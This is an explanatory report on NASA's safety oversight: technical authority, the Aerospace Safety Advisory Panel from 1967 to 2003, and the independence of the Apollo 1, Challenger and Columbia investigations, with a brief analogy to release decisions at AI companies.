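# Independent technical authority at NASA after Columbia, and independent safety oversight for AI companies

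## What a technical authority is, and what can make a safety body independent

A technical authority is a person who has formal power to set the technical requirements a system must meet, and to grant or refuse exceptions to them, but who is not responsible for the system's cost or schedule. NASA, the US space agency, adopted the idea after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, because the board that investigated the accident had recommended something like it. NASA already had an outside safety panel, which Congress had set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the panel could only give advice. Both arrangements reflect a worry that people who must deliver a spacecraft on time are badly placed to judge, on their own, whether it is safe enough to fly.

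### Who decides what in a NASA program

NASA organises most of its work into projects and programs. A project, such as a single telescope or capsule, has its own requirements, budget, beginning and end. A program starts and directs one or more projects. NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) gives three kinds of official the title of "authority".

Programmatic authorities, or "program management," control the money and the schedule. They are the heads of the mission directorates (the large divisions that run science or human spaceflight) and the program and project managers below them. Institutional authorities manage the services and facilities that every project uses, such as procurement, legal advice and buildings. Technical authorities oversee the technical side of projects in three fields: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA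 appoints and funds them separately from the projects they oversee. The NASA administrator formally delegates technical authority through officials such as the chief engineer to named individuals at the field centers where the work happens.

Most of the people who do that work hold none of these titles. They are line engineers, whose job is to design, build and operate the system rather than to check it.

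For years, the chains of authority for funding and engineering met one level below the administrator, because the associate administrator supervised both the mission directorates and the chief engineer. In May 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the mission directorates would report directly to the administrator and that the associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer. On paper, the two chains now meet only at the administrator.

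Responsibility for setting requirements is also divided. *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* (NASA, 2024) separates programmatic requirements, which concern what a project will deliver, from institutional requirements, which concern how NASA works and apply to every project. Technical standards are institutional requirements, and the technical authorities are responsible for those in their own fields. A project manager can decide how many people a capsule should carry, but cannot alone decide how much pressure its tanks must withstand.

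### Waivers, and why they tempt managers

A waiver is written permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. NASA uses the term only once the requirement is under configuration control, meaning that nobody may change it without formal approval. It calls relief granted before then a "deviation", which raises the same safety question.

A large spacecraft has many requirements, and some turn out to be stricter than the vehicle needs or to make no sense for it. NASA treats waiving or adjusting such requirements as a normal part of the work. The office that imposed the requirement must approve the exception unless it has delegated that job, managers one level up must hear of the request in time to overrule the decision, and the project must keep a record.

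Problems arise when the person who wants an exception can also grant it. A manager who refuses a waiver immediately and publicly faces a late launch, idle contractors and awkward questions about the budget. Granting the waiver avoids these consequences and usually causes no others for the manager, because most parts that fall slightly short of specification still work. Each successful flight then seems to justify granting the next waiver more easily.

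The Columbia investigators wrote that schedule pressure had led managers to accept parts performing below specification, on the grounds that earlier flights with such parts had succeeded (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, Space.com, 2003). NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, in February 2004, and the White House and Congress were watching to see whether it could keep to a timetable. The shuttle and station schedules had become so closely linked that delaying any shuttle mission threatened the Node 2 date, even a mission like Columbia's last, which did not go to the station.

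This can happen without cynical managers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, thought the standards slipped "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes this remark. It also quotes Feynman's comparison of how managers and engineers at NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. The managers put it at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers at about 1 in 100.

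Past success could not settle that disagreement. If each flight has a probability p of disaster and flights are independent, the probability of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission, after 24 safe returns. The probability of 24 safe returns was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, on the engineers' estimate and more than 99.9% on the managers'. Those 24 flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The shuttle program ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

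### Advising, assuring and deciding

People use "oversight" for several different kinds of check on an organisation's managers. An adviser offers an opinion. Safety assurance staff check and report on other people's safety work but have no power to decide, while a technical authority does have that power. Using one word for all three obscures how differently they work when something goes wrong late.

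In an invented example, a rocket with a crew is due to launch in seven days. One of its valves shuts off fuel to an engine, and the written requirement is that it close within 50 milliseconds when cold. In a final test it takes 70. The same type of valve has flown nine times without trouble. A line engineer reports the result but does not know the cause. Fitting a new valve would take three weeks, so the project manager asks for a waiver.

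Suppose the only check is a panel of outside advisers that meets four times a year. Its members may not hear of the valve until after the launch. If someone tells them in time, they can write a letter saying that nobody should fly with an unexplained fault. The manager reads the letter, thinks about the nine good flights, and signs the waiver. The panel can do nothing more inside the project, but if its charter allows, it can publish the letter, and then the manager has to explain the decision to other people.

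If safety assurance has the job instead, an officer checks that the technicians ran the test properly and recorded the failure, and that the waiver request contains the required analysis. If a page of the analysis is missing, the officer reports it and the manager has it written, which completes the file. The officer may still think the valve is a bad risk and can tell a superior so, but the manager has the authority to sign the waiver, and the launch goes ahead.

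With a technical authority in charge of the 50-millisecond requirement, the manager can't waive it alone, and the rocket stays on the ground until the technical authority agrees to an exception. If engineers chose 50 milliseconds because damage begins at 200, and they can show that the valve will not slow down further, a waiver for one flight may be reasonable. If nobody can explain why the valve slowed, it might take 70 milliseconds again on the next cold morning, or 300, and the technical authority should refuse the waiver. The official can still make the wrong decision if they don't understand the valve well enough, and NASA says the value of its technical authorities depends on the skills and resources of the people in the role.

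NASA's actual procedure is less absolute than this. The program manager remains responsible for the safe conduct of the program and formally accepts the risk, but only after the technical authorities have agreed that it is acceptable. If the risk is to people, they or their official spokesperson must also agree to take it. A technical authority can therefore hold up a launch but cannot order one. Anyone who objects to a decision can also take a "formal dissent" (called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020) up through the levels of management, as far as the administrator. The administrator also has a budget and launch dates to defend, so a technical authority's independence ends at that level.

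One office can do two of these jobs. NASA's safety and mission assurance staff check other people's work and also hold technical authority in their own field. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* nonetheless separates the functions, listing control over requirements and waivers as one attribute of a safer organisation and an independent safety assurance organisation as another.

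### Six tests of independence

Calling a safety body "independent" is not very informative unless readers also know what it is independent of and what makes it so. Six questions cover most of this.

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? If the head of the supervised organisation can dismiss a member over an unwelcome finding, the members know it before they write the finding. Fixed terms help, and so does a rule that nobody may remove a member without stated cause.
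2. Who pays them? A project manager who funds the checkers can starve them without ever arguing with them. Money from elsewhere in the same organisation removes that particular lever, though it leaves the top of the organisation holding another.
3. Do they have their own staff and data? In the valve case, advisers who depend on the manager's briefing learn of the slow valve only if the manager mentions it. Even with the raw test results in hand, they need somebody who can read them.
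4. Who sets their agenda? A body that may only answer the questions put to it will miss whatever its client would rather not ask.
5. Can they publish? For a body that cannot decide anything, this is often the only source of pressure, since outsiders can then ask managers why they ignored the advice.
6. Can they stop work? It matters just as much who can overrule the stop, how quickly, and whether the person who does so has to sign for it.

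Most safety bodies pass some of these tests and fail others. NASA's technical authorities can hold up a launch, and their funding does not come from the projects they oversee. But they are NASA employees under the same administrator as the program managers, and they normally take disagreements up the chain within the agency rather than to the public. An outside advisory panel may have members who do not answer to the agency and reports that anyone can read, but no power to stop a launch.

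The tests of independence depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to just count how many a body passes. Power to stop work, for example, is of little use to people who never see the project's test results. The tests can also conflict. Officials who know a project's hardware in detail and rule on its waivers every week come to feel its deadline pressure and make friends with its staff, while people distant enough to avoid this tend to learn about problems late.

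### Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

Three accidents killed 17 astronauts and shaped the safety bodies NASA has today.

On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal on the pad in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and materials that would normally smoulder burn fiercely in those conditions. Investigators never identified the ignition source but thought an electrical arc was most likely. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. The fire killed all three crew members, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee.

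The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between segments of its solid-fuel booster rockets. After a freezing night, the rings were too stiff to seal, and hot exhaust escaped through a joint and ruptured the external fuel tank.

Columbia was also fatally damaged during launch, but it did not break up until 16 days later. On January 16, 2003, 81.7 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. The air slowed the light foam almost at once while the shuttle kept going, so the two collided at about 545 miles per hour (880 kilometres per hour). The impact breached the wing's heat protection. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air entered through the breach and melted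 the aluminium structure inside until the shuttle broke up. All seven crew members died, and two more people died in a helicopter crash during the search for debris.

People who write about AI companies cite this history because they see similar pressures at those companies. *Reflections on safety*, written by a former test engineer, compares the race to train general-purpose AI models to the push to launch Challenger, and developers' incomplete understanding of those models to NASA's incomplete understanding of the O-rings. AI companies, too, must sometimes decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release. Unless someone else has the power to decide, the people responsible for the release date make that choice.

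## The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel from the Apollo 1 fire to its resignation, 1967–2003

When fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in January 1967, NASA had no central safety office. In the early 1960s it had a small Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human spaceflight program, but by 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. From then on, each program's contractors and project offices handled safety themselves, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

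In response to the fire, Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices at headquarters and the human spaceflight centers, and it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The new offices got their money from the programs they were supposed to check, so an independent opinion would have to come from the panel. This kind of panel was familiar, since outside experts had been advising the government on nuclear reactor safety for about two decades.

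### What Congress gave the panel

Section 6 of the NASA Authorization Act of 1968 (Public Law 90-67) required the panel to review the safety studies and operations plans "referred to it" and report on them. The panel also had to advise the administrator on the hazards of planned operations and on whether safety standards were adequate, and to do whatever else the administrator asked. NASA's *Background*, a short web history of the panel, reprints the provision.

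The panel had no authority to approve a flight, delay one or refuse a waiver. On a strict reading of its mandate, it also could not choose its own subjects, because it could review only plans referred to it.

NASA later interpreted the mandate more broadly. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, which is undated but cites a 1993 executive order, allowed the members to examine anything at NASA that they believed involved safety, with priority given to human flight. The administrator appointed up to nine members for six-year terms and could extend a term by up to six more years. No more than four could be NASA employees, and according to the Columbia investigators few employees had served in recent years. The members chose their own chair. NASA's head of safety and mission assurance sat with them but had no vote.

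That official's office also provided the panel's budget, which NASA estimated at $555,000 a year, including the equivalent of three full-time staff. The staff were NASA employees who took direction from the chair, but the administrator appointed their executive director, who approved the panel's agendas and arranged its visits to NASA and contractor sites. The charter lapsed after two years unless the administrator renewed it.

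The panel therefore depended on NASA for its members, money, staff and most of its information. When it criticised how NASA had organised its safety offices, as it did in 2002, it was criticising the office that funded it. It could gather some information itself. Its charter directed it to send observers to the reviews where managers decided whether a shuttle was ready to fly. By 2000 it also kept a standing team for the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, whose members visited regularly and talked to workers without an appointment.

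The panel's best means of pressure was publicity. It presented an annual report to the administrator and the public, and members testified when Congress asked. At least in the early years, though, NASA's managers saw the report before Congress did. John Yardley, who headed NASA's shuttle work, reviewed the final draft of the report for 1978 with his people and discussed it with a panel member before the panel's staff sent it to the administrator. The staff then asked the administrator for approval to pass copies on for Congress.

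### The report for 1978

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* for 1978 covers a year in which NASA was preparing the shuttle for its first flight. Each of the panel's nine members gathered facts on one subject, such as avionics, propulsion or the heat-resistant tiles, and the panel met about every two months. It concluded that the shuttle was fit for its first crewed orbital flight and would probably make it close to the planned date of September 1979, but the flight did not take place until April 1981.

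The members gave the solid-fuel rockets one sentence in the summary, writing that the rockets seemed to be performing well and that the problems that had arisen had been solved. Seven years later, a leaking joint in one of those rockets destroyed Challenger.

The members did give one warning that looks better in hindsight. They thought the shuttle was ready to fly as a development vehicle, but not yet as a routine carrier. Before NASA used it that way, they wanted the agency to review some of its designs, equipment, procedures and "philosophies", and to plan early so that the first flights would yield the right data. They put this gently, calling the shuttle's development "brilliant" and adding that their recommendations implied no reservations about the first flight.

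NASA came to treat the shuttle as an operational vehicle, a mistake that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed in 2003 among the organisational causes of the second shuttle accident.

### The warning about the planning horizon

By 2000 the shuttle was carrying parts of the International Space Station into orbit, and its replacement was years away. In its *Annual Report for 2000* (2001), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel worried that NASA was planning as though the shuttle would soon retire, though it had no concern about the next flights.

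A short planning horizon makes safety improvements look like a waste of money. If a hypothetical better hydraulic system took six years to design and install, managers who expected the shuttle to retire in eight years would get only two years of benefit and would probably refuse to pay for it. If the shuttle actually flew for another twenty years, they would have given up fourteen years of lower risk. The panel thought that twenty more years was possible, and it asked NASA, the White House and Congress to commit to a realistic service life. It wanted to improve crew escape, which was possible in flight only during a controlled glide below 20,000 feet, and the hydraulics, whose backup lines ran so close together that a single failure nearby could disable them all.

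NASA agreed with the finding about the planning horizon. A year later, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) reported that the situation had deteriorated. Budget pressure had shortened the shuttle program's planning horizon further, and money meant for long-term safety had gone into current operations. NASA had put off improvements to engine monitoring, cockpit electronics and wiring, including some that were ready to install. The panel's first finding was that current and proposed budgets could not maintain the existing level of risk, let alone reduce it.

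The members said their concern for safety had "never been greater". They also wrote that safety had "not yet been compromised" and that NASA always met its requirements for acceptable risk. They explained that their concern was about the future. Experienced workers were still getting good results out of ageing equipment, but the workers were retiring and the equipment was wearing out. Nobody could say exactly where safe operation ended, so even well-meaning managers might go past that point without knowing it.

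Richard Blomberg, who chaired the panel, took this warning to Congress in April 2002, less than ten months before Columbia broke up. He testified that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety, although his concern was for the longer term rather than the next two or three flights. The New York Times reported his testimony, and a Reuters story in Dawn, *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*, repeated it.

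NASA responded in 2002 by extending the shuttle's planned life and setting up a Service Life Extension Program, which was close to what the panel had asked for. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003) welcomed the decision and praised NASA's progress on the panel's concerns. The panel labelled NASA's replies to its recommendations "open", "continuing" or "closed". In a correction slip dated March 24, 2003, it marked as closed its requests for a full appraisal of shuttle and station budgets, an analysis of spare parts in case upgrades were delayed, and quick repair of safety-critical ground facilities.

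A recommendation could be closed before NASA had fixed the problem. In the same report, the members called the growing backlog of maintenance and repair "a major concern". In 2000, NASA had presented Congress with a package of the upgrades, to be completed by 2008. The Columbia investigators found that, with a few exceptions, NASA had either postponed them or not approved them.

### The removals of 2001

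Between the two warnings, NASA replaced most of the panel. In April 2001 it adopted a new charter that required members to rotate, and soon afterwards it asked two consultants and five of the nine members to step down. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, left at about the same time.

The removals became a scandal two days after Columbia's loss, when *Experts fired after questioning safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003) reported in the New York Times that some of the departed members believed NASA had wanted to suppress their criticism. The article also reported that Kauderer had quit in anger at the removals. Seymour Himmel, one of the removed members, told the newspaper that the panel had been "telling it like it was". A NASA spokeswoman said the agency had wanted younger and more skilled members and that the change had nothing to do with "shooting the messenger".

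Broad and Hulse placed the removals after the panel's 2002 warning, but the panel's own account dates them to the spring of 2001, so NASA cannot have removed the members for a report that came out in March 2002. It might have been reacting to the February 2001 report, but the members had mostly praised NASA's safety work in it. There was also an ordinary case for rotating members, since Himmel had been the panel's propulsion specialist in 1978 and was still there 23 years later.

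After the replacements, the panel, still under Blomberg, issued the sharper warning of 2002, though according to Broad and Hulse the warning drew partly on the departed members' work. NASA's motive remains uncertain, but the head of the agency had the power to change the charter and then ask most of the panel's members to leave. The panel reported that the turnover had delayed its work and that the new members had only begun to settle in by the end of the year.

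### What the panel missed

In its report for 2000, the panel wrote that it was "clear that safety was always placed ahead of cost and schedule". It cited launches that NASA had delayed to resolve safety problems, and workers who called a "time out" when they were unsure about a task.

A year earlier, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same program. NASA had chartered the team after several close calls, and it worked from October to December 1999. It found that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with the team, and found that managers at times disregarded the safety time-outs.

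The panel had been too optimistic before. In 1996 NASA was handing much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The panel reviewed the change that November and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia investigators wrote that these "passing grades proved temporary", because in the following years NASA lost experienced engineers and came to rely on the contractor to find and solve problems.

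The panel's members finished the report for 2002 before Columbia was lost and published it afterwards, unchanged except for a notice of mourning. "The Panel wishes to emphasize that NASA is safe", they wrote. They were worried about hazards that inspections had caught late or missed, and gave examples from that year: leaking hydrogen and oxygen lines, cracks in the fuel-line liners, and firing circuits that failed at the launch of mission STS-112 in October. Their examples did not include the piece of foam that came off the external tank on the same flight and hit a solid rocket booster. The same kind of event would destroy Columbia three months later.

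Yet in the same report, the members wrote that NASA's safety oversight staff no longer had independent lines of reporting and funding, a weakness the Columbia investigators would soon put at the centre of their analysis. They recommended moving safety engineers into the design teams, with their own funding and a separate channel for reporting problems. They also noted that NASA employees saw a safety job as the end of a career, and wanted the managers of major programs to have worked in safety.

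### The resignation of September 2003

The Columbia board's report, published in August 2003, has little about the panel in its chapter on organisational causes. The board described the panel as a senior advisory committee, noted that its support staff generally consisted of NASA employees, and wrote that it "technically remains an independent oversight body". The word "technically" is about the strongest criticism in the description. None of the chapter's fourteen closing findings on NASA's safety system is about the panel. The board also relied on the panel's expertise, citing a briefing by one of its members, the retired admiral Walter Cantrell, on how the Navy keeps its submarines safe.

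Press accounts made the verdict sound harsher. CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* referred to "sharp criticism" from the board and Congress, and FlightGlobal mentioned criticism of the panel's lack of influence.

On September 22, 2003, all nine members and both consultants resigned. Shirley McCarty, who had succeeded Blomberg as chair, told the administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", according to NASA's press release *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). O'Keefe replied that many kinds of oversight at NASA needed strengthening and that the idea of the panel had to evolve, SpaceNews reported.

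Others gave less diplomatic reasons. One member told the New York Times that leaving was the "honorable thing" to do, while others complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), a summary of press reports. Panel member Art Zygielbaum said NASA had ignored the problems that led to Columbia's loss, according to a Houston Chronicle story quoted by NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency. The panel issued no report for 2003, and in November NASA appointed a new panel.

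### Unseeing or unheard

Zygielbaum's complaint implies that the panel saw the danger but could not get NASA to act. The record supports him on funding, ageing equipment and the position of safety staff. The panel raised these problems before the accident, and NASA often agreed with a finding but then changed little.

But the panel told NASA and Congress in three annual reports in a row that the shuttle was currently safe to fly. Even if its members had been able to stop launches in January 2003, they would have had little reason to stop Columbia's, because their report for 2002 called NASA safe. More money for the upgrades that NASA had put off would probably not have saved the crew either. The panel's report for 2001 named upgrades to engines, cockpit electronics, wiring and a radiator valve, and the external tank upgrade in NASA's own package was a new way of welding the tank. The panel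 had also asked for a better crew escape system in its report for 2000, but NASA was then still studying designs for one. The panel's recommendation to give safety engineers their own funding and reporting channel was the most likely to have helped, but it came too late for NASA to act on before the flight.

The reassurances also weakened the warnings. The 2002 warning to Congress that safety concerns had never been greater came with an assurance that nothing was yet wrong. After the accident, several people who had heard the panel's testimony told Broad and Hulse that they doubted budgets had undermined safety.

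The members saw so little partly because they had few ways to investigate. In its first briefings, NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop work at the first sign of trouble. The board concluded after a seven-month investigation that this was not true. A part-time panel with a staff of three, whose visits NASA arranged, was more likely to accept such an account. These limits do not entirely excuse the panel, because the 1999 assessment team also worked for NASA and needed only three months to find that the program was treating past success as proof of safety.

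## Who investigated the Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia accidents

Like the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the investigators of NASA's three fatal accidents relied in part on the agency they were examining, though they worked under far more public attention. Their independence mattered because investigators largely decide what counts as the cause of an accident, and therefore what the agency has to change.

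| | Apollo 204 Review Board (1967) | Rogers Commission (1986) | Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | NASA's deputy administrator | The president | A NASA plan reserved seven seats for holders of certain posts; NASA chose the chair; the board added five members |
| Members working for NASA | 6 of 8 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Who paid | NASA | NASA | NASA, through a separate budget under the chair |
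| Who did the work | About 1,500 people from government, industry and universities | A small staff, with NASA teams for most of the analysis | A staff of more than 120, with about 400 NASA engineers |
| Who held the evidence | The board | Mostly NASA, on the commission's behalf | The board, in its own database |
| Who received the report | NASA's administrator | The president | Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the families, all at once |

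Alexander Brown, a historian of technology, and Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the Columbia board's staff, compare the resulting reports in *NASA Cultures* (2006). Brown puts the cost to NASA at $31 million for the Apollo 1 investigation, $75 million for Challenger and $152.4 million for Columbia. In 2003 consumer prices, the first two cost about $170 million and $126 million, so the Apollo 1 investigation was both the least independent and the most expensive.

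### The Apollo 204 Review Board

NASA officially called the Apollo 1 mission Apollo 204. Deputy administrator Robert Seamans set up the Apollo 204 Review Board by oral instruction on the day of the fire, and it met in Florida the next day, according to the board's own account. Seamans put its terms in writing a week later, in NASA's *Memorandum For the Apollo 204 Review Board*. The board was to report to the administrator, James Webb, and nobody could release the final report without his approval.

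Seamans named nine members. Six worked for NASA, including the chair, Floyd Thompson, who directed the Langley Research Center. George Jeffs was chief engineer for Apollo at North American Aviation, which built the capsule. Franklin Long of Cornell University was the only member from outside government and the space industry, and he asked to leave when he realised the work was full-time. An explosives expert from the federal Bureau of Mines replaced him, and Seamans made Jeffs a consultant instead of a member, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft. That left six NASA employees and two people from other federal agencies, whom *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, lists.

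Some members of the Apollo 1 review board were investigating their own work. John Williams directed spacecraft operations at the Kennedy Space Center, where the crew had died, and he oversaw the panel that reviewed the test procedures. George White was in charge of reliability and quality for the Apollo program, and he examined the program's design reviews.

The board had firm control of the evidence. It impounded documents, secured the launch complex and had technicians take apart both the burnt capsule and a nearly identical one.

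At NASA's request, leaders in Congress put off a full investigation until the board had finished. Reporters wrote that the full story would never come out, because most of the board's members were NASA employees. According to Brown, Donald Rumsfeld, then a Republican representative from Illinois, objected at the House hearings in April that members were investigating failures in areas they were responsible for, and he suspected that they had defined their task narrowly to avoid larger problems in NASA's management. He also asked why NASA had no separate safety organisation.

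Senator Walter Mondale had found out about a harsh critique of North American's management and manufacturing that NASA had kept from Congress. General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, had sent it to the company in 1965. When Mondale asked about it, one senior NASA official denied knowing of such a report, and Webb then declined to release it.

Even so, the board was hard on NASA. It called the test "extremely hazardous", although nobody had classed it as hazardous beforehand. It found poor design, workmanship and quality control, and the people dismantling the capsule found a wrench socket left inside. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), judged the review objective and cited these criticisms as evidence. It also reported that Webb filled the board with NASA staff on the grounds that only people who knew Apollo well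 could investigate something so complex.

The board wrote a single paragraph on how NASA had let these conditions arise. It concluded that the Apollo team had been so devoted to the difficult problems of space travel that it had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Seamans had expressly told the board to consider organisation and management, so its instructions allowed it to say much more.

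### The Rogers Commission and Feynman's appendix

Six days after the Challenger accident, President Ronald Reagan took the investigation away from NASA and gave it to a commission led by William Rogers, a lawyer and former secretary of state. Its 13 members included engineers, physicists, a test pilot, an Air Force general and an aerospace journalist. Sally Ride, an astronaut, was the only member then working for NASA.

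The commission still needed NASA's engineers to analyse the wreckage and flight data. In mid-February, when the commission began to suspect that the launch decision had been flawed, Rogers asked NASA to keep anyone involved in that decision off the agency's investigating teams.

Many of the hearings were public. At one of them, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in ice water, and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. The O-rings had to spring back within a fraction of a second to seal the booster joints.

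The commission found that the failed joint caused the accident, then examined the decision to launch. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold weather. During the discussion, a senior manager told the company's vice-president of engineering to put on his management hat instead of his engineering hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The commission also criticised NASA's safety staff as ineffective and its launch schedule as too ambitious for its resources.

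Feynman felt that the main report did not do justice to his views, which he set out separately in appendix F. There he compared the managers' estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle, 1 in 100,000, with the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The higher estimate of risk was based on experience. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people near the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. The rate fell to perhaps 1 in 50 without the early flights of new designs, and special care over parts and inspections might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a vehicle carrying people had to be much more reliable than these uncrewed rockets, in effect treating the need for safety as evidence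 of it.

Feynman made a similar objection to NASA's claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded a ring by as much as a third of its radius, and NASA based the claim on the fact that a ring would fail only if the erosion went about three times as deep. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

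According to Brown, he could think of only two explanations for the gap between the estimates. Either the managers were being dishonest to keep the shuttle's funding, or they and the engineers were hardly communicating.

### How the Columbia board remade itself

After Challenger, NASA drew up a plan for investigating future disasters. The administrator, Sean O'Keefe, followed it when he convened a board about an hour and a half after controllers lost contact with Columbia. The plan reserved seven seats for people in particular jobs, such as chief of safety for the Air Force or head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration, so NASA could not choose most of the members after learning what had happened. O'Keefe gave the one seat reserved for a NASA official to Scott Hubbard, director of the Ames Research Center, and chose a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chair. NASA's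 chief engineer and its head of safety also took part, without votes.

The members did not think this made them independent enough, and in their first week they proposed rewriting their charter. O'Keefe signed the new charter on February 18, after three drafts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the new charter gave the chair power to appoint members and control over a separate budget. The board would have its own technical staff and records, members could publish minority reports, and NASA would receive the final report at the same time as everyone else. O'Keefe also released the board from NASA's standard procedures for investigating accidents.

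By March 5 the board had added five members: a retired industrialist, a former Air Force secretary, a Nobel laureate in physics, a space policy scholar and Sally Ride, who had left NASA by then. Gehman also asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation the senior managers who had prepared and run Columbia's flight. O'Keefe reassigned several people, and the chief engineer and head of safety went back to their regular jobs.

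The Columbia Accident Investigation Board first kept its documents in a NASA database. It decided this was unacceptable and had the Justice Department set up a separate one. The board could then see everything NASA's task force produced, but the task force had no access to the board's own files. Even so, more than 45,000 of the roughly 75,000 documents came from the task force. To avoid taking NASA's analysis on trust, the board had a team led by a Navy nuclear engineer advise it on which results to check and run separate tests where necessary.

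Witnesses could speak to the board in confidence. Their statements were not under oath, and only board members and a few staff could read them freely. The board thought that people who feared dismissal or prosecution would otherwise keep quiet, but confidentiality meant that the public could not see some of the evidence.

The five members added to the board came from outside government, so NASA made them full-time federal employees and paid them from congressional appropriations that it administered. The board explained that this protected them from lawsuits over their work, which were a real possibility because they were examining a large shuttle contract. But the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory committees to announce their meetings and open them to the public, exempts committees made up entirely of full-time federal employees. A critic could therefore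 object that NASA was paying its own investigators and that their employment allowed them to deliberate in private.

The board said that the act's formalities did not suit a fast, full-time investigation. It held public hearings and frequent press briefings, and it promised to publish significant findings immediately. Its final report was harsh, and nothing in it suggests that the salaries made the board more lenient.

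The board also listened to Congress, whose oversight committees had asked it to review the whole history of the shuttle program. Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, called the board's members "independent, focused, inquiring, tough" when he opened the hearing published as *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004). He also said that he and the committee's senior Democrat had written to Gehman that summer to suggest that NASA should have a detailed plan for reorganising itself before it flew the shuttle again. The board then made a recommendation of that kind.

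### The 2005 law on investigation commissions

In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, Congress assigned the investigation of future accidents of this kind to a presidential commission instead of NASA. The president must appoint it within seven days of the loss of a space shuttle, the International Space Station, any other crewed US vehicle that the government owns or has under contract, or a person aboard one of them. The commission has 15 members, four of whom the president picks from lists provided by the party leaders in the House and Senate. Federal employees, members of Congress and NASA contractors cannot serve. The commission must identify the cause and all contributing factors, and report to the president, Congress and the public.

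These rules would have excluded all the final members of the Apollo board and at least seven of the Columbia board's 13 members. The ban on federal employees has a drawback, because the Columbia board's experienced accident investigators came mostly from the armed forces and the Federal Aviation Administration.

The provisions now form chapter 707 of title 51 of the US Code, and no president has had to use them. They did not apply when thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024, because the capsule landed intact and its crew came home safely on another spacecraft.

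### Whether independence made investigators look further

Brown's comparison of the three accident reports seems to support what people often expect, that independent investigators will look beyond the broken part to the organisation that let it break. The Apollo board wrote mostly about wiring, coolant, oxygen and the final hours before the fire, and gave less than a tenth of its report to how the capsule was built and inspected. The Rogers Commission gave one chapter to the physical cause and four to the launch decision, the history of the O-ring problem, the safety program and the schedule, but treated these as contributing causes. The Columbia board gave organisational causes as much weight as physical ones.

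The Columbia board was closer to NASA in origin than the Rogers Commission, but it went further in criticising both NASA and people outside the agency. Vaughan notes that the commission, which reported to the president, blamed NASA's leaders for the overloaded launch schedule without mentioning the outside demands and limits on them. The Columbia board held the White House and Congress partly responsible. Its criticism of NASA also shows that investigators do not always spare whoever appoints them.

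A rival explanation is that ideas about accidents had changed. From the late 1970s, social scientists such as Barry Turner and Charles Perrow studied how organisations produce disasters without anyone intending harm. Vaughan argued in her 1996 book on Challenger that NASA and its contractor had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because flights kept succeeding. The Apollo board had no such research to use. Some of it was available by 1986, but the Rogers Commission's footnotes cite only hearings and company or NASA documents. The Columbia board drew heavily on this research. Vaughan largely wrote its chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, so she is not a neutral judge of which report was better.

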